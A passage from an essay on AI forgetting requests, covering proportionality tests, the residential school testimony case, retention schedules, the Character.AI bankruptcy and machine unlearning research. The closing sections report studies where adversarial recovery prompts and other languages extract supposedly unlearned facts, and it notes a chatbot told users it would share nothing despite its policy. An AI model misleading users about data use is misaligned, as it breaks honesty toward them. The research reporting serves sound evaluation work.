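Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use a proportionality test to decide whether a government may restrict a right. For a forgetting request, it would consist of four questions:

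1. Does the request have a legitimate aim?
2. Would removing the information serve that aim?
3. Would a smaller change do?
4. Does the aim justify what other people would lose?

Suppose a restaurant owner wants a chatbot to forget a 2019 inspection that found rats in his kitchen. If he wants to hide a continuing problem from his customers, the request fails the first question. If he has since cleaned the kitchen and passed an inspection, and objects that the chatbot describes the old report as current, his aim is legitimate. But the chatbot could give the report's date and mention the later inspection, so removal fails the third question.

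The answer to the third question depends on how the person making the request describes its aim. *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) distinguishes between systems that never knew something or have forgotten it exactly, systems that have forgotten it imperfectly, and systems that know it but don't act on it. A filter achieves only the last, so a developer that treats every complaint as one about outputs will always find that a smaller change is enough. The person making the request should therefore state its aim.

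The test as I have set it out also favours the developer, who keeps the information unless the requester can justify removing it. One could equally ask whether keeping the information has a legitimate aim, and whether keeping less of it would achieve that aim. European law does something like this when a person objects to the use of her data. In close cases, the decision-maker should apply the test to both keeping and removing the information.

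The fourth question still requires a judgement, and the test has no rule for making it. But the earlier questions will have removed the requests that a date or a correction could satisfy, and the decision-maker has to explain each remaining decision so that others can criticise it. For most requests this seems the best of the three methods, as long as legal holds come first.

### The testimony of residential school survivors

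The hardest real case of this kind involves paper documents and recordings, not AI. From the 1860s to the 1990s, Canada required more than 150,000 First Nations, Inuit and Métis children to attend church-run, government-funded residential schools. Staff and other pupils abused thousands of them. A 2006 settlement of the survivors' lawsuits created the Independent Assessment Process, which let survivors claim compensation for sexual abuse and serious physical abuse.

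Each claimant wrote an account of the abuse, with dates and places, and identified the abuser. If the claim didn't settle, an adjudicator questioned the claimant in a private hearing. The adjudicator then worked out the payment from a table that gave points for the acts and the harm they had caused. Points suited this purpose because the parties had agreed on the table in advance and the result had to be a sum of money.

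More than 38,000 people applied, and the process left behind their applications, recordings and transcripts of hearings, medical reports and the adjudicators' decisions. *SCC rules residential school survivors' testimony should be kept private* (Robinson, 2017) reports that the records also covered claimants' psychiatric, financial and prison histories. The dispute over what to do with them reached the Supreme Court of Canada in *Canada (Attorney General) v. Fontaine* (2017).

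The case for destruction rested on a promise of secrecy. Everyone who attended a hearing had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Phil Fontaine, who led the Assembly of First Nations (AFN) when it helped negotiate the settlement, said the aim was that "nobody except the survivor would have access to the story of the survivor". Claimants told the court that they wouldn't have taken part without that assurance. The churches relied on it too, because by joining the process they gave up the chance to contest accusations in court.

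About 32 percent of claims included allegations against another pupil, who often came from the same community as the claimant. The official in charge of the process warned that disclosure could lead to violence or self-harm. One woman said her community was so small that people could identify her even without her name.

The argument for keeping the records was historical. The settlement had also set up a Truth and Reconciliation Commission to document the schools, and the commission wanted the records to go to the national archives. The National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation, which keeps the commission's collection, argued that destroying them would deny later generations knowledge they needed to heal. It also said nobody could judge the records' importance while the wounds were still "raw".

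The federal government agreed that the records were essential to history. It argued that they were government records, which no one may legally destroy without the written consent of Canada's chief archivist. One judge on the Ontario Court of Appeal, Robert Sharpe, accepted this argument, reasoning that officials couldn't promise more confidentiality than the law allowed. The guide for applicants supported his view, since it said that only the National Archivist could destroy government records. A fixed ranking of reasons wouldn't have settled the matter, because both sides had a serious legal argument.

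In 2014, Paul Perell, the judge supervising the settlement, ordered the records destroyed after 15 years. Until then, each survivor could choose to preserve their own. Some Catholic organisations argued that survivors should also need the organisations' consent, but the Court of Appeal rejected this because it would have taken away survivors' control of their own stories.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order in October 2017. It gave no weight to the guide, which wasn't part of the settlement, and held that Perell had the power to decide what happened to the records whether or not they belonged to the government. Sending them to the archives would have let strangers read them eventually, since Canada's privacy law protects personal information for only 20 years after a person's death. The judges refused to "conscript" the survivors' stories for public education. They also noted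 that survivors had already given the commission more than 7,000 statements.

The court acknowledged that some claimants had died before anyone offered them the choice to preserve their records. It said that no perfect outcome was possible, but that destroying records some people wanted to keep was a "lesser injustice" than disclosing records most people had expected to stay private.

The court was right to leave the choice to survivors, but very few have made one. Walker (2026), in *Feds launch new IAP notice program*, reports that only 109, about 0.3 percent, have preserved their records. Indigenous experts and psychologists had recommended community meetings to explain the options, but Perell left the meetings out of the plan he approved in 2018 over confidentiality concerns. The organisers relied on a four-month advertising campaign in 2019, information packages for Indigenous communities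 and a website.

Only 34 letters went to individual survivors, all living outside Canada. A survivor interviewed for Walker's *Only 34 Survivors received letters about Residential School record destruction* (2026) knew about the deadline but wasn't sure how to preserve his records. The silence of the other 99.7 percent is therefore weak evidence that they want the records destroyed. In November 2026 the government announced another round of advertisements, again without contacting survivors individually.

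The AFN may now change its position. In 2014 it supported "outright destruction". If the court decided to keep the records, the AFN wanted them redacted, sealed for at least 100 years and held by the National Centre, because it feared that the federal government might alter or minimise the history. *Resolution calls for AFN to reverse position in IAP court case* (Walker, 2026) describes a draft resolution that would withdraw the AFN's support for destruction and seek a delay. The resolution cites new information about missing children and unmarked graves, and asks for independent reviewers to search the testimony for evidence of deaths and burials. The chiefs are due to consider it at an assembly from 6 to 10 December 2026.

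McLeod (2026) reports in *Clock ticks down on destruction of records documenting residential school abuses* that a private company will destroy the records on 19 September 2027 unless something changes. That is 15 years to the day after the deadline for claims.

It would be better to ask each survivor privately before then, and to delay the destruction if that takes longer. Some survivors could reasonably object that they are counting on the promised date, or that a letter could reveal to a relative that someone had made a claim. But lawyers who represented claimants already know who they are and could perhaps contact them discreetly. A survivor who asks for immediate destruction should get it.

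### Sealing or destroying

When the people deciding are in serious doubt about a record, they should usually seal it until they know more, because they can still destroy it later but can't bring it back once it's destroyed. The National Archives will reconsider an appraisal when there is compelling evidence that it needs review, but that only helps if the records still exist. If Canada had destroyed the testimony in 2017, the chiefs could not reconsider what should happen to it.

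Sealing a record instead of destroying it avoids a certain loss but risks a leak, which is also permanent. Phil Fontaine argued that even a seal of a hundred years or more would only postpone the harm, because descendants or researchers would one day learn who had abused whom.

A sealed copy is therefore better than destruction when somebody can name a likely use for it, the seal is likely to hold, and nobody has promised the people concerned that the record will disappear. The testimony clearly has important uses, but survivors were told it would stay private, and Phil Fontaine didn't believe any seal could guarantee that.

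For records without such a promise, a simple comparison can help. It is ordinary arithmetic about risk, not an archival rule. Keep a sealed copy if

(chance that someone needs it × its value then) > (chance of a leak × harm of a leak) + upkeep

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to seal some old chat logs for two years. It estimates a 10 percent chance that someone will need them, in which case they would be worth £1 million. It puts the chance of a leak at 2 percent, the harm at £2 million and the upkeep at £10,000. The two sides are

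0.10 × £1,000,000 = £100,000

(0.02 × £2,000,000) + £10,000 = £50,000

so it should keep them. If the chance of a leak is 5 percent, the second line becomes £110,000, and it should destroy them. The answer flips at 4.5 percent, and hardly anyone can tell a 2 percent risk of a leak from a 5 percent one. The comparison is more useful for showing which estimate matters most than for giving an answer. Here the developer would learn that it should look hard at its security before deciding.

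The numbers are more misleading when one person bears the harm and others get the benefit. Suppose about 40 million Canadians would each value access to the survivors' testimony at $10. The total benefit would be $400 million, or about $10,500 for each of the 38,000 claimants. The arithmetic would then favour opening the records unless the average claimant would suffer more than $10,500 in harm. If Canada had twice as many people, a survivor would have to suffer twice as much for the calculation to favour keeping her records closed. That can't be right, because her claim to privacy doesn't weaken when more people are curious about her.

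When the harm falls on one person, the decision-maker should first ask whether she agrees to the information being kept. If nobody can ask her, the decision-maker should consider whether keeping it would spare someone else a harm about as serious as hers. Public curiosity wouldn't meet that standard, but a family's need to find where a missing child is buried might. Reviewers who searched the testimony only for deaths and burials would intrude much less than an open archive, but they would still break the promise that nobody else would have access to it.

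### Five requests

A nurse wants a chatbot to forget that a court auctioned her flat fourteen years ago to pay a debt she has since cleared. The developer should agree, because the debt is no longer relevant to how anyone should treat her and she has no public role. A bank considering her for a loan can check her credit record instead. Her case closely resembles Costeja González's.

A mayor who took bribes from a builder nine years ago, and was convicted, makes the same request shortly before an election. The developer should refuse, because voters need to know how he used the power he is asking them to give him again. It should also make sure the chatbot gives the date, the sentence and the result of any appeal. If he had left politics and his only conviction was for a fight outside a bar when he was twenty, he would have a much better claim.

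A novelist discovers that a chatbot can recite whole pages of her novels, which its developer never licensed. She wants it to forget the books and stop discussing them. The developer should stop the recitation and leave the novels out of future training unless she licenses them. The chatbot should still be able to discuss them, though. The deciding reason is that copyright covers her text, not discussion of it. Whether the developer must also change the current model depends on whether training it broke the law in her country.

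A health agency asks a developer to remove a protocol for making a virus spread more easily from a model whose weights it is about to publish. The developer should agree and train the model without the protocol before releasing it. The deciding reason is that one successful attack could kill a huge number of people, and the developer couldn't recall the weights afterwards. The few laboratories that need the protocol can read it elsewhere. The developer should keep as much of the rest of virology in the model as it can, because the agency asked about only one protocol and doctors need the wider subject.

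In a final example, a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug for 31 patients, two of whom die. The developer proposes to delete the logs because they contain the patients' names. It should not be allowed to, because investigators need the logs to find out what went wrong, and the developer would benefit if the logs disappeared. Someone independent should hold a sealed copy, with the names, so investigators can trace each patient. Engineers fixing the fault can work from a copy that replaces the names with codes.

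Suppose one of the surviving patients then asks the developer to erase her name. The developer can immediately remove it from every working copy, but must keep it in the sealed copy until the investigation and any lawsuits are over. Unlike the residential school survivors, she did not testify under a promise of secrecy, and she may need the logs herself if she decides to sue.

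## Setting retention periods in advance

No rule fixed how long the developer of the hospital's AI system had to keep its logs, so the developer could propose deleting them after two patients had died. Records managers, who look after an organisation's files while it still uses them, try to set retention periods in a retention schedule before anyone has a stake in how long the files are kept.

A retention rule made early is harder to write in one party's favour because nobody knows yet whom it will hurt. A developer that promises in January to keep its agents' logs for two years can't know what they will contain in June. If it waits to choose a period until after an accident in June, it will know what the logs contain, and even a reasonable period will look suspicious.

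Rules also save an enormous amount of work, since software can apply one to a million old chats overnight.

The protection has limits, because a developer can guess that logs will hurt it more often than they help and could set a seven-day retention period for everything. US agencies can't do this, because the National Archives has to approve their retention schedules after public comment.

People can also misuse a good retention policy by applying it only when it suits them. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, had a policy on destroying papers it no longer needed. In October 2001, as investigators took an interest in Enron, one of the firm's lawyers suggested reminding the audit team of the policy, and staff shredded large numbers of documents. A jury convicted the firm, but the US Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because the judge had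 instructed the jury wrongly. A retention schedule is a defence only if staff follow it routinely and stop destroying relevant records when a legal hold begins.

### How a schedule entry works

The National Archives has to set retention periods for its own records too. One entry in its *NARA Records Schedule* (2008) covers its files on federal advisory committees, the panels that advise government agencies.

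| Part of the entry | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Kind of record | Charters, correspondence, membership lists, and copies of reports and official notices |
| Event that starts the clock | The committee ends |
| Period | 5 years |
| Final action | Destroy |
| Authority | Item 8c of General Records Schedule 16, a set of rules for records that many agencies hold |
| Exception for holds | None in the entry itself, because a legal hold suspends every entry |

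The event that starts a retention period can matter more than the number of years. With a period of five years from the end of a committee, staff would destroy the committee's first charter in 2019 if it ran from 2010 to 2014. If the government kept renewing the committee until 2024, they would keep the same charter until 2029.

Under other entries, staff keep some briefing papers for three years or until they no longer need them, whichever comes sooner, and some statistical records until the later of those two dates. "No longer needed" is a weak test because the office that holds the records decides when it applies. A privacy policy that promises to keep data "as long as necessary" has the same fault.

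The schedule also treats the official copy of a document differently from its duplicates. The National Archives keeps the signed copies of its offices' quarterly performance reports permanently and destroys other copies after two years. If nobody has decided yet what to do with a type of record, its entry reads "disposal not authorized", even for staff members' files from outside committees that have no real effect on the agency.

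### What European regulators found

Many organisations don't have anything this clear. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities across Europe examined how organisations handle requests for erasure. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), combined their findings from 764 organisations, of which 431 were public bodies and 325 were private. Seven problems kept coming up:

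1. *Procedures.* Seventeen authorities found organisations whose procedure for handling requests was missing, incomplete or out of date. One organisation assumed that personal data in emails didn't count.
2. *Training.* Many organisations trained staff rarely or only in general terms, so employees could fail to recognise a request when one arrived.
3. *Information.* Thirteen authorities found organisations that told people too little about the right or how to use it.
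4. *Exceptions.* More than a dozen authorities saw organisations struggle with the legal grounds for refusing. Some applied an exception automatically, without looking at the case.
5. *Retention periods.* Some organisations, especially small ones, couldn't work out how long to keep data. One took the longest period that applied to any of its activities and used it for all of them.
6. *Back-ups.* Half of the authorities had concerns about these. Many organisations had no way of applying a request to their back-ups and simply waited for a new copy to overwrite the old one.
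7. *Anonymisation.* Organisations often anonymised data instead of deleting them, and some did it badly, by masking part of a record or replacing names with codes.

Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average", which is probably too generous, because the EDPB suspects that some of the 7,943 organisations contacted did not reply because they feared an investigation or had no procedure to describe. Most of those that answered had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. The results are therefore weak evidence about a chatbot company with millions of users, but the last two problems apply directly to AI.

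The EDPB accepts that editing a back-up may be unwise. It wants organisations to keep a record of erasure requests and apply them again if they restore the back-up. AI developers also save earlier versions of their models. A developer that restores one after a fault could undo all the unlearning done since, unless it kept a similar record of requests to reapply.

Weak anonymisation matters because chats are so detailed. In *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley (2026) that people's conversations can identify them even without their names. OpenAI makes an exception for deleted chats that it has stripped of identifying details, so users' privacy depends on how thoroughly it removes those details.

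### A schedule for one AI service

The EDPB describes a "data deletion matrix", a table that lists the legal basis and retention period for each type of data, as a good practice. The table below is a similar matrix for an imaginary chatbot that can also act as an agent. The last column shows whether each period is one that developers already publish or one proposed here.

| Record | Event that starts the clock | Period | Final action | Basis |
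|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats the user deletes | The user presses "delete" | 30 days | Delete | Published by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Chats nobody deletes | The user's last visit | 2 years, with a warning near the end | Delete | Proposal |
| Chats flagged for breaking the rules | The flag | 2 years for the text and the safety score | Delete both | Text: Anthropic's published maximum. Score: proposal |
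| Saved memories | The user deletes the memory or the chat behind it, or a year passes without use | 30 days | Delete, and rebuild any summary that drew on it | Period: OpenAI's limit for logs of deleted memories. Events and rebuilding: proposal |
| Agent logs | The task ends | 2 years | Delete | Proposal |
| Safety reports and the test results behind them | Publication | Permanent | Give a copy to a public archive | Proposal |
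| Raw training data | The developer withdraws the last model trained on them | 3 years, sealed | Destroy, after offering an archive anything that survives nowhere else | Proposal |
| Lists of what each model trained on | The training run ends | Permanent | Give a copy to a public archive, without personal details | Proposal |
| Filtering records | The training run ends | Permanent, sealed if they could help an attacker | Give a copy to an archive | Proposal |
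| Retired weights | The developer withdraws the model | The company's lifetime | Transfer a sealed copy to an archive | Period: Anthropic's promise. Transfer: proposal |

A legal hold would suspend any line of the schedule. A successful erasure request would override the retention period for that person's data, so the woman from the patients' forum wouldn't have to wait for the raw training files to expire. Once a regulator had approved the schedule, it would be the authority for each line.

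The 30-day limits start only when a user deletes something, so they don't cover a chat that someone wrote in 2023 and forgot. Anthropic announced a limit for some of these chats in August 2025, when it said it would keep them for up to five years if users allowed it to train on them. The choice of two years is a judgement. It gives people who return after a long break a fair chance of finding their chats, and it stops a company from keeping private conversations for a decade by default.

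Anthropic's retention limit is longer for safety scores than for flagged chats, so it could keep a score for up to five years after deleting the chat. An old score might help the company notice a dangerous user who returns. But without the chat, nobody can check the score and the user can't show that it was a mistake, so the score and the chat should expire together.

Two years would be a safer retention period for agents' logs than the AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems, because lawsuits can start long after the event. If a system decides on someone's benefits or right to stay in a country, the developer should keep the log until that person can no longer challenge the decision.

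The retention period for raw training data is the hardest to set. Three years matches the usual time limit for copyright lawsuits in the United States, and a developer that destroys the files too early can't identify a forget set when somebody asks for one. The files also contain a lot of personal information, so the table lists them as sealed. A regulator who cared more about privacy than copyright could reasonably choose one year.

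### Waiting for the next training run

Dates work well for chats because a developer can delete one without touching the others. Weights have no natural expiry date.

The practical time to drop data is just before the next training run, when the developer has to assemble a collection anyway and leaving out a page takes almost no extra work. The retention schedule would then be tied to the day the developer finalizes the collection. The developer could publish that date in advance, as a tax office publishes its filing deadline.

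The wait could still be long. Suppose the developer accepts the woman's request in March 2027, finishes collecting data for its next model in June, releases that model in November, and withdraws the old one in August 2028. Her posts would influence a chatbot for 17 months after the developer agreed to remove them. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", and the EDPB is still considering guidance on what that means for back-ups, which are far easier to change than weights. A developer that relies on the next training run should therefore also commit to a deadline for withdrawing the old model, and keep a filter in place until then.

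"The next run" also has to mean training from scratch. Developers often make a new version by training an existing model further, so the new version starts with whatever information the old weights held. A model trained on text that an older model wrote could also pick up some of the same information indirectly. Otherwise, a company could release three new versions in a year without removing any information.

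### Memories that outlast the chat

A chatbot's saved notes, such as "allergic to nuts", and its summaries of old chats can outlast the chats they came from, so the retention schedule needs a rule for them too.

The simplest rule is that a note expires with the chat it came from. This rule is hard to apply when a summary draws on forty chats and the user deletes one of them. The software can't reliably remove one chat's contribution from the summary, so it should discard the summary and write a new one from the other thirty-nine.

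Some users would object if deleting their chats also deleted the chatbot's notes about them. Someone who clears her chat list to tidy it may still want the chatbot to remember her allergy. The developer could ask her when she presses "delete", and remove the notes if she doesn't answer. If she wanted them kept, she would have to mention her allergy again, but if the developer kept notes she wanted removed, her husband might see something on a shared computer that she thought was gone.

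Notes can also go out of date. A chatbot that noted a user's pregnancy in March could ask about the baby in December, after a miscarriage. Deleting notes that go unused for a year wouldn't prevent that, so the chatbot probably needs to delete notes about health, work and relationships much sooner, or check with the user before relying on them again.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Companies often keep data on the assumption that they will continue to look after it. Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, stored every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and told users in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wanted to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets.

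Those assets included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Some users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, and that the company's risk scores for flagged users were also included.

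In its privacy policy, the company said that it did not sell personal information for money. Smalley reports that the policy also let it transfer personal data if somebody bought the company, and that the company had updated the policy on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer. The chatbot told users who asked that it would share nothing without their permission, and few people would have checked that answer against the policy.

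A newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million for the Character.AI platform. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the signed contract required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users for consent again. Character.AI's assurances to the buyer about users' consent would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer did not commit to any privacy rules after that.

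More than forty attorneys general objected, arguing that the buyer would have no duty to honour deletion requests, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Saubestre thought that the old policy would still bind a buyer until users agreed to a new one. The court's final order could settle the question either way. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the court, at the states' urging, had already appointed a privacy ombudsman to examine the sale.

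Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that it is selling to a data buyer. It says the chats are being transferred so that people can keep using their accounts, and that the buyer will not receive any under-18 users' accounts or data. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026.

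The company's argument is reasonable for active users, many of whom would be upset to lose characters they had talked to for years. It is much weaker for people who tried the app once and forgot about it. Even if the buyer were paying only for the American accounts, the price would come to about $1.50 each. Deleting accounts after two years without use would have cost the company little and left it with less private information to sell.

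Leaving out the children's accounts helps, but the company didn't say who will keep or delete them. At least seven families have sued over suicides or other harm that they blame on the chatbots, and some of the chats may be evidence. Someone who was fifteen when she wrote to a character in 2023 may count as an adult now.

Character.AI's bankruptcy sale also includes its models. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built them, because the company may have had no right to some of the data. If the models were trained on children's chats, the buyer will get models shaped by those chats, even though it won't get the accounts. If the company had kept a permanent list of what each model was trained on, the court could have found this out quickly.

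A schedule could include a separate rule for bankruptcy or a sale of the company. The company would ask each user whether to transfer her chats, and delete them if she didn't reply within, say, 90 days. An outside party would hold a sealed copy of any chats that might be needed in a lawsuit. A bankruptcy judge might set this rule aside to raise more money for creditors, so the company should still keep retention periods short, which would leave fewer chats to sell.

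## Choosing how to remove the information and checking that it is gone

When a developer deletes a chat under a retention schedule, anyone with access to the storage can check that the file is gone. Checking that information is gone from a model is much harder. Removal methods vary widely in cost, and the cheaper ones leave more of the information behind, so the developer has to decide how thorough the removal needs to be, based on the reason for the request. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop giving out her old address needs a less thorough removal than someone whose medical records the developer should never have had.

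### Three strengths of forgetting

The methods correspond to the three modes of forgetting that Aslam and colleagues distinguish. Exclusion and retraining aim to ensure that a system never knows the information, unlearning usually achieves imperfect forgetting, and suppression only stops a system from acting on what it knows. By "know", they mean only that the system has encoded something it can reproduce or use.

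Aslam and colleagues also argue that people may demand more of machines than of each other. Nobody can insist that a friend completely forget an embarrassing evening, because human memory doesn't allow it and people can't be obliged to do what they are unable to do. But a developer can retrain a model, so they think complete forgetting may sometimes be obligatory. Being able to retrain a model doesn't by itself create a duty to do so, though. For example, a company could retrain its largest model to remove one restaurant review, but hardly anyone would say that it must.

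Their argument against relying on suppression is stronger. Suppose a state recorded where all its citizens went and promised never to use the records. Even if every citizen believed the promise, they would still object to the state having the records. The woman who never agreed to let a developer train on her forum posts could make the same objection to a filter that only suppresses what the model learned from them.

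Aslam and colleagues discuss two companies that faced this choice. One of them, Stability AI, trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, on a huge collection of web pictures that included a lot of explicit material. For version 2.0 it filtered the collection more strictly and trained from scratch, which made explicit images harder to produce. Artists had also complained that the generator could imitate their styles, and wanted the company to remove their work from the training data. The company could evidently retrain without unwanted pictures, but its founder, Emad Mostaque, confirmed that it hadn't removed the artists' work.

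Stability AI was building a new version anyway, so this isn't good evidence that retraining is affordable in general. For the same reason, leaving out the artists' pictures would have added little to the cost, though it might have made the model worse. The company later let artists opt out of the training data for version 3.0, but Aslam and colleagues criticise this for shifting the work onto the artists.

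GitHub's Copilot, an assistant that writes computer code, learned from public code, some of it under licences that set conditions on reuse. When users found that it could produce near copies of existing code, GitHub added a filter that blocks exact matches, but the model kept the patterns it had learned. The filter may satisfy programmers who object to word-for-word copying, but it doesn't help those who object to the training. It could also miss a copy in which a few names have changed.

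### What each method costs and guarantees

*Exclusion* takes very little work and guarantees that the model never trained on the files, so it suits every reason for forgetting. However, it only helps with future models.

The guarantee covers the files and not the information in them. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained image models on collections that contained close variants of a target picture, then retrained them from scratch without the target. They could still reconstruct something very like the target from the retrained model, but not when the collection contained no variants. They conclude that even retraining fails to meet the definition of unlearning. This seems too harsh, since the usual definition only requires a model that never saw the forget set. But meeting that definition would not help the person in the picture much, so a developer should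 search for near copies before finalising the forget set.

*Retraining* gives the same guarantee for a model that people already use. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) reports that retraining a large model often costs millions of dollars and takes weeks. Retraining best suits data the developer had no right to use, because it also removes whatever the model gained from that data.

A model retrained without a person's data may still produce claims about that person. Savelli and colleagues trained small models on biographies of 1,000 invented actors. One actor, Monica Hughes, was born in 1987, but a model that had never been trained on her biography gave her birth year as 1984 instead of responding that it had no information. Retraining would therefore be a poor remedy for the public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong.

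*Unlearning* usually means further training that pushes the model away from the answers in the forget set. The better methods also train it on other material, so that it keeps the rest of its knowledge. Savelli and colleagues tested two models. On the larger, which has 3 billion weights, unlearning ran about 7 to 42 times faster than retraining. The fastest method did not work on that model, which still answered questions about the forgotten actors as well as before. On the smaller model, the same method also ruined the answers about actors it was supposed to remember.

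They also compared forgetting whole people with forgetting single facts about them. They scored how closely the larger model's answers matched the correct ones, before and after unlearning, and compared the result with a retrained model. For whole people, the best method closed

(49.2 − 32.4) / (49.2 − 29.2) = 0.84

of the gap between the original model and the retrained one. For single facts, the best method closed only

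(47.6 − 39.2) / (47.6 − 29.6) ≈ 0.47

The small removals worked less well, which is a problem for a developer that wants to remove as little as possible. Unlearning alone doesn't guarantee that the information is gone, so it makes most sense as a temporary measure when somebody has a strong claim to removal and the next training run is far off.

*Suppression* is quick, takes few resources and is easy to undo. It doesn't guarantee that the information is gone from the weights, so it only addresses complaints about what the system tells people. The developer also has to decide how much to block. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that paraphrases get through if too little is blocked, and that blocking too much removes answers the model could have learned from other material.

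Suppose that a retrained model would still give one of the blocked answers with probability *r*, and that suppression cuts this probability to *s*. The two systems then differ by at least *r* − *s*, where the difference is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. The woman on the patients' forum also discussed her illness in a newspaper interview, which she is happy to leave online. If a retrained model would name her illness 40 percent of the time because of the interview, and a filter allows it 5 percent of the time, the difference is at least

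0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35

She wants that difference because she asked the developer to stop the chatbot from naming her illness. If she had asked the developer only to remove the posts, the filter would hide an interview that nobody had complained about.

Cong and colleagues try to avoid the problem by correcting the model's probabilities each time it answers. One small assistant model estimates what the forgotten material contributed, and another restores what similar material supports. On questions where the forgotten and similar material overlap, the system leaked 22.2 percent less than an earlier correction method. The method still only suppresses the information, because the main model's weights don't change.

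*Editing a memory store* means deleting an entry that the model looks up, along with any summary made from it. It takes almost no computation, and the developer can search the store to confirm that the entry is gone. This fully satisfies a request to delete saved chats and memories, as long as no model has trained on them. *Co-LMLM* (2026) tests extending this to general knowledge, using a small language model that looks up facts in an external database. A developer could then remove a fact by deleting its entry, without any training.

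### Matching a retrained model

Most unlearning methods aim to produce a model that behaves like one retrained without the forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) showed that a large family of methods can't reliably do this. These methods need little compute because they adjust the weights using only the forget set.

The difficulty is that developers train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on following instructions, then on safety. Two models that go through the same stages in a different order end up with different weights. Yu and colleagues proved, for simple linear models, that unlearning then drives the two models further apart. After enough steps, the gap between their predictions grows at least as fast as

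(1 + *g*)^*t*

where *t* is the number of steps and *g* is a positive number that depends mainly on the forget set and the size of each step. If *g* were 0.05, then 100 steps would multiply the gap by about 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131. Two models that are far apart can't both be close to the same retrained model, so a method that ignores the order of training must fail for at least one of them.

Nobody has proved this for large language models, but experiments suggest it. Yu and colleagues trained models with between 1 billion and 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied three common unlearning methods to one of the datasets. The models diverged within a few steps of unlearning. The effect of unlearning on their accuracy in a maths test varied by more than 20 percent depending on the training order. The models usually forgot a dataset most slowly if they had learned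 it last.

The proof doesn't cover methods that also use the data the model should keep, methods that prepare for deletion during training, or certified methods that rely on stronger assumptions, so better unlearning may still be possible. But it means a method's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another, even if both were trained on the same data.

### Testing with questions

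Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* that asking a model about the forgotten material can be a very misleading way to check that it is gone. They taught a model with 3 billion weights about 200 fictional authors, then tried six ways of making it forget some of them.

They first asked ordinary questions and scored each method from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means that a statistical test can hardly distinguish the model's answers from those of a model that never learned about the authors. Two methods left the weights alone and steered the model through its prompt. These methods scored 0.27 and 0.41 when the model had to forget two authors, and almost 0 when it had to forget twenty. The other four changed the weights by further training (fine-tuning), and three of them scored above 0.9 every time.

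The researchers then tested the four fine-tuning methods with prompts designed to recover the information, and another AI model judged whether each answer revealed it. The judge found leaks in 72.8 to 84.3 percent of tests, depending on the method, compared with 87.5 percent for the model before any unlearning. One method that had scored 0.999 on ordinary questions still leaked in 74.7 percent of these tests. The team announced the findings in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, published on Microsoft Research's blog on 30 November 2026.

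The study's recovery tests covered only two authors and 40 questions, on one small model that the researchers had recently taught the facts. Results might differ for a person's details that a large model picked up from the web. When one of the researchers checked ten answers by hand, three of the judge's decisions were wrong, and two of those counted a false answer as a leak. The study gives no leak rate for a model that never learned about the authors, so some of the 72.8 percent may be false alarms. Still, in three of the ten answers the model repeated a whole sentence about an invented author word for word, which chance can't explain.

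A test in one language can miss information that remains in another. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, translated questions about fictional authors into seven combinations of language and script. Most methods failed to remove facts in languages other than the one used for unlearning. Unlearning in several languages at once gave better results in every language left out of the unlearning.

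Lizzo and Heck's second paper, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), describes a Llama 3 model that unlearned the facts in English. It passed their test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. Gupta and colleagues found much less leakage, in only 2.95 percent of plain questions in seven other languages. But they don't report how often the model could answer those questions before unlearning, so it may never have been able to answer them in Arabic or Japanese.

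The two teams also got opposite results for NPO, a popular method that trains a model to treat the answers it must forget as bad examples. When the model had to forget a tenth of the authors, NPO scored 0.94 in the tests by Gupta and colleagues and 0.03 on Lizzo and Heck's Llama 3 model, where the pass mark is 0.1. The teams used different models, which may explain the difference. A developer should test its own model and not rely on a method's published score.

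Lizzo and Heck recommend three levels of testing. Testers would first ask the original questions, then repeat them in other wordings, languages and formats, and finally deliberately try to recover the information. Lizzo and Heck say that testing can provide better evidence of deletion but can't certify it. The first two levels are probably enough for a person worried about what a neighbour might learn from a chatbot. The third is essential for dangerous knowledge, because the people the developer is worried about would try hardest to recover it.

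### Checking inside the model

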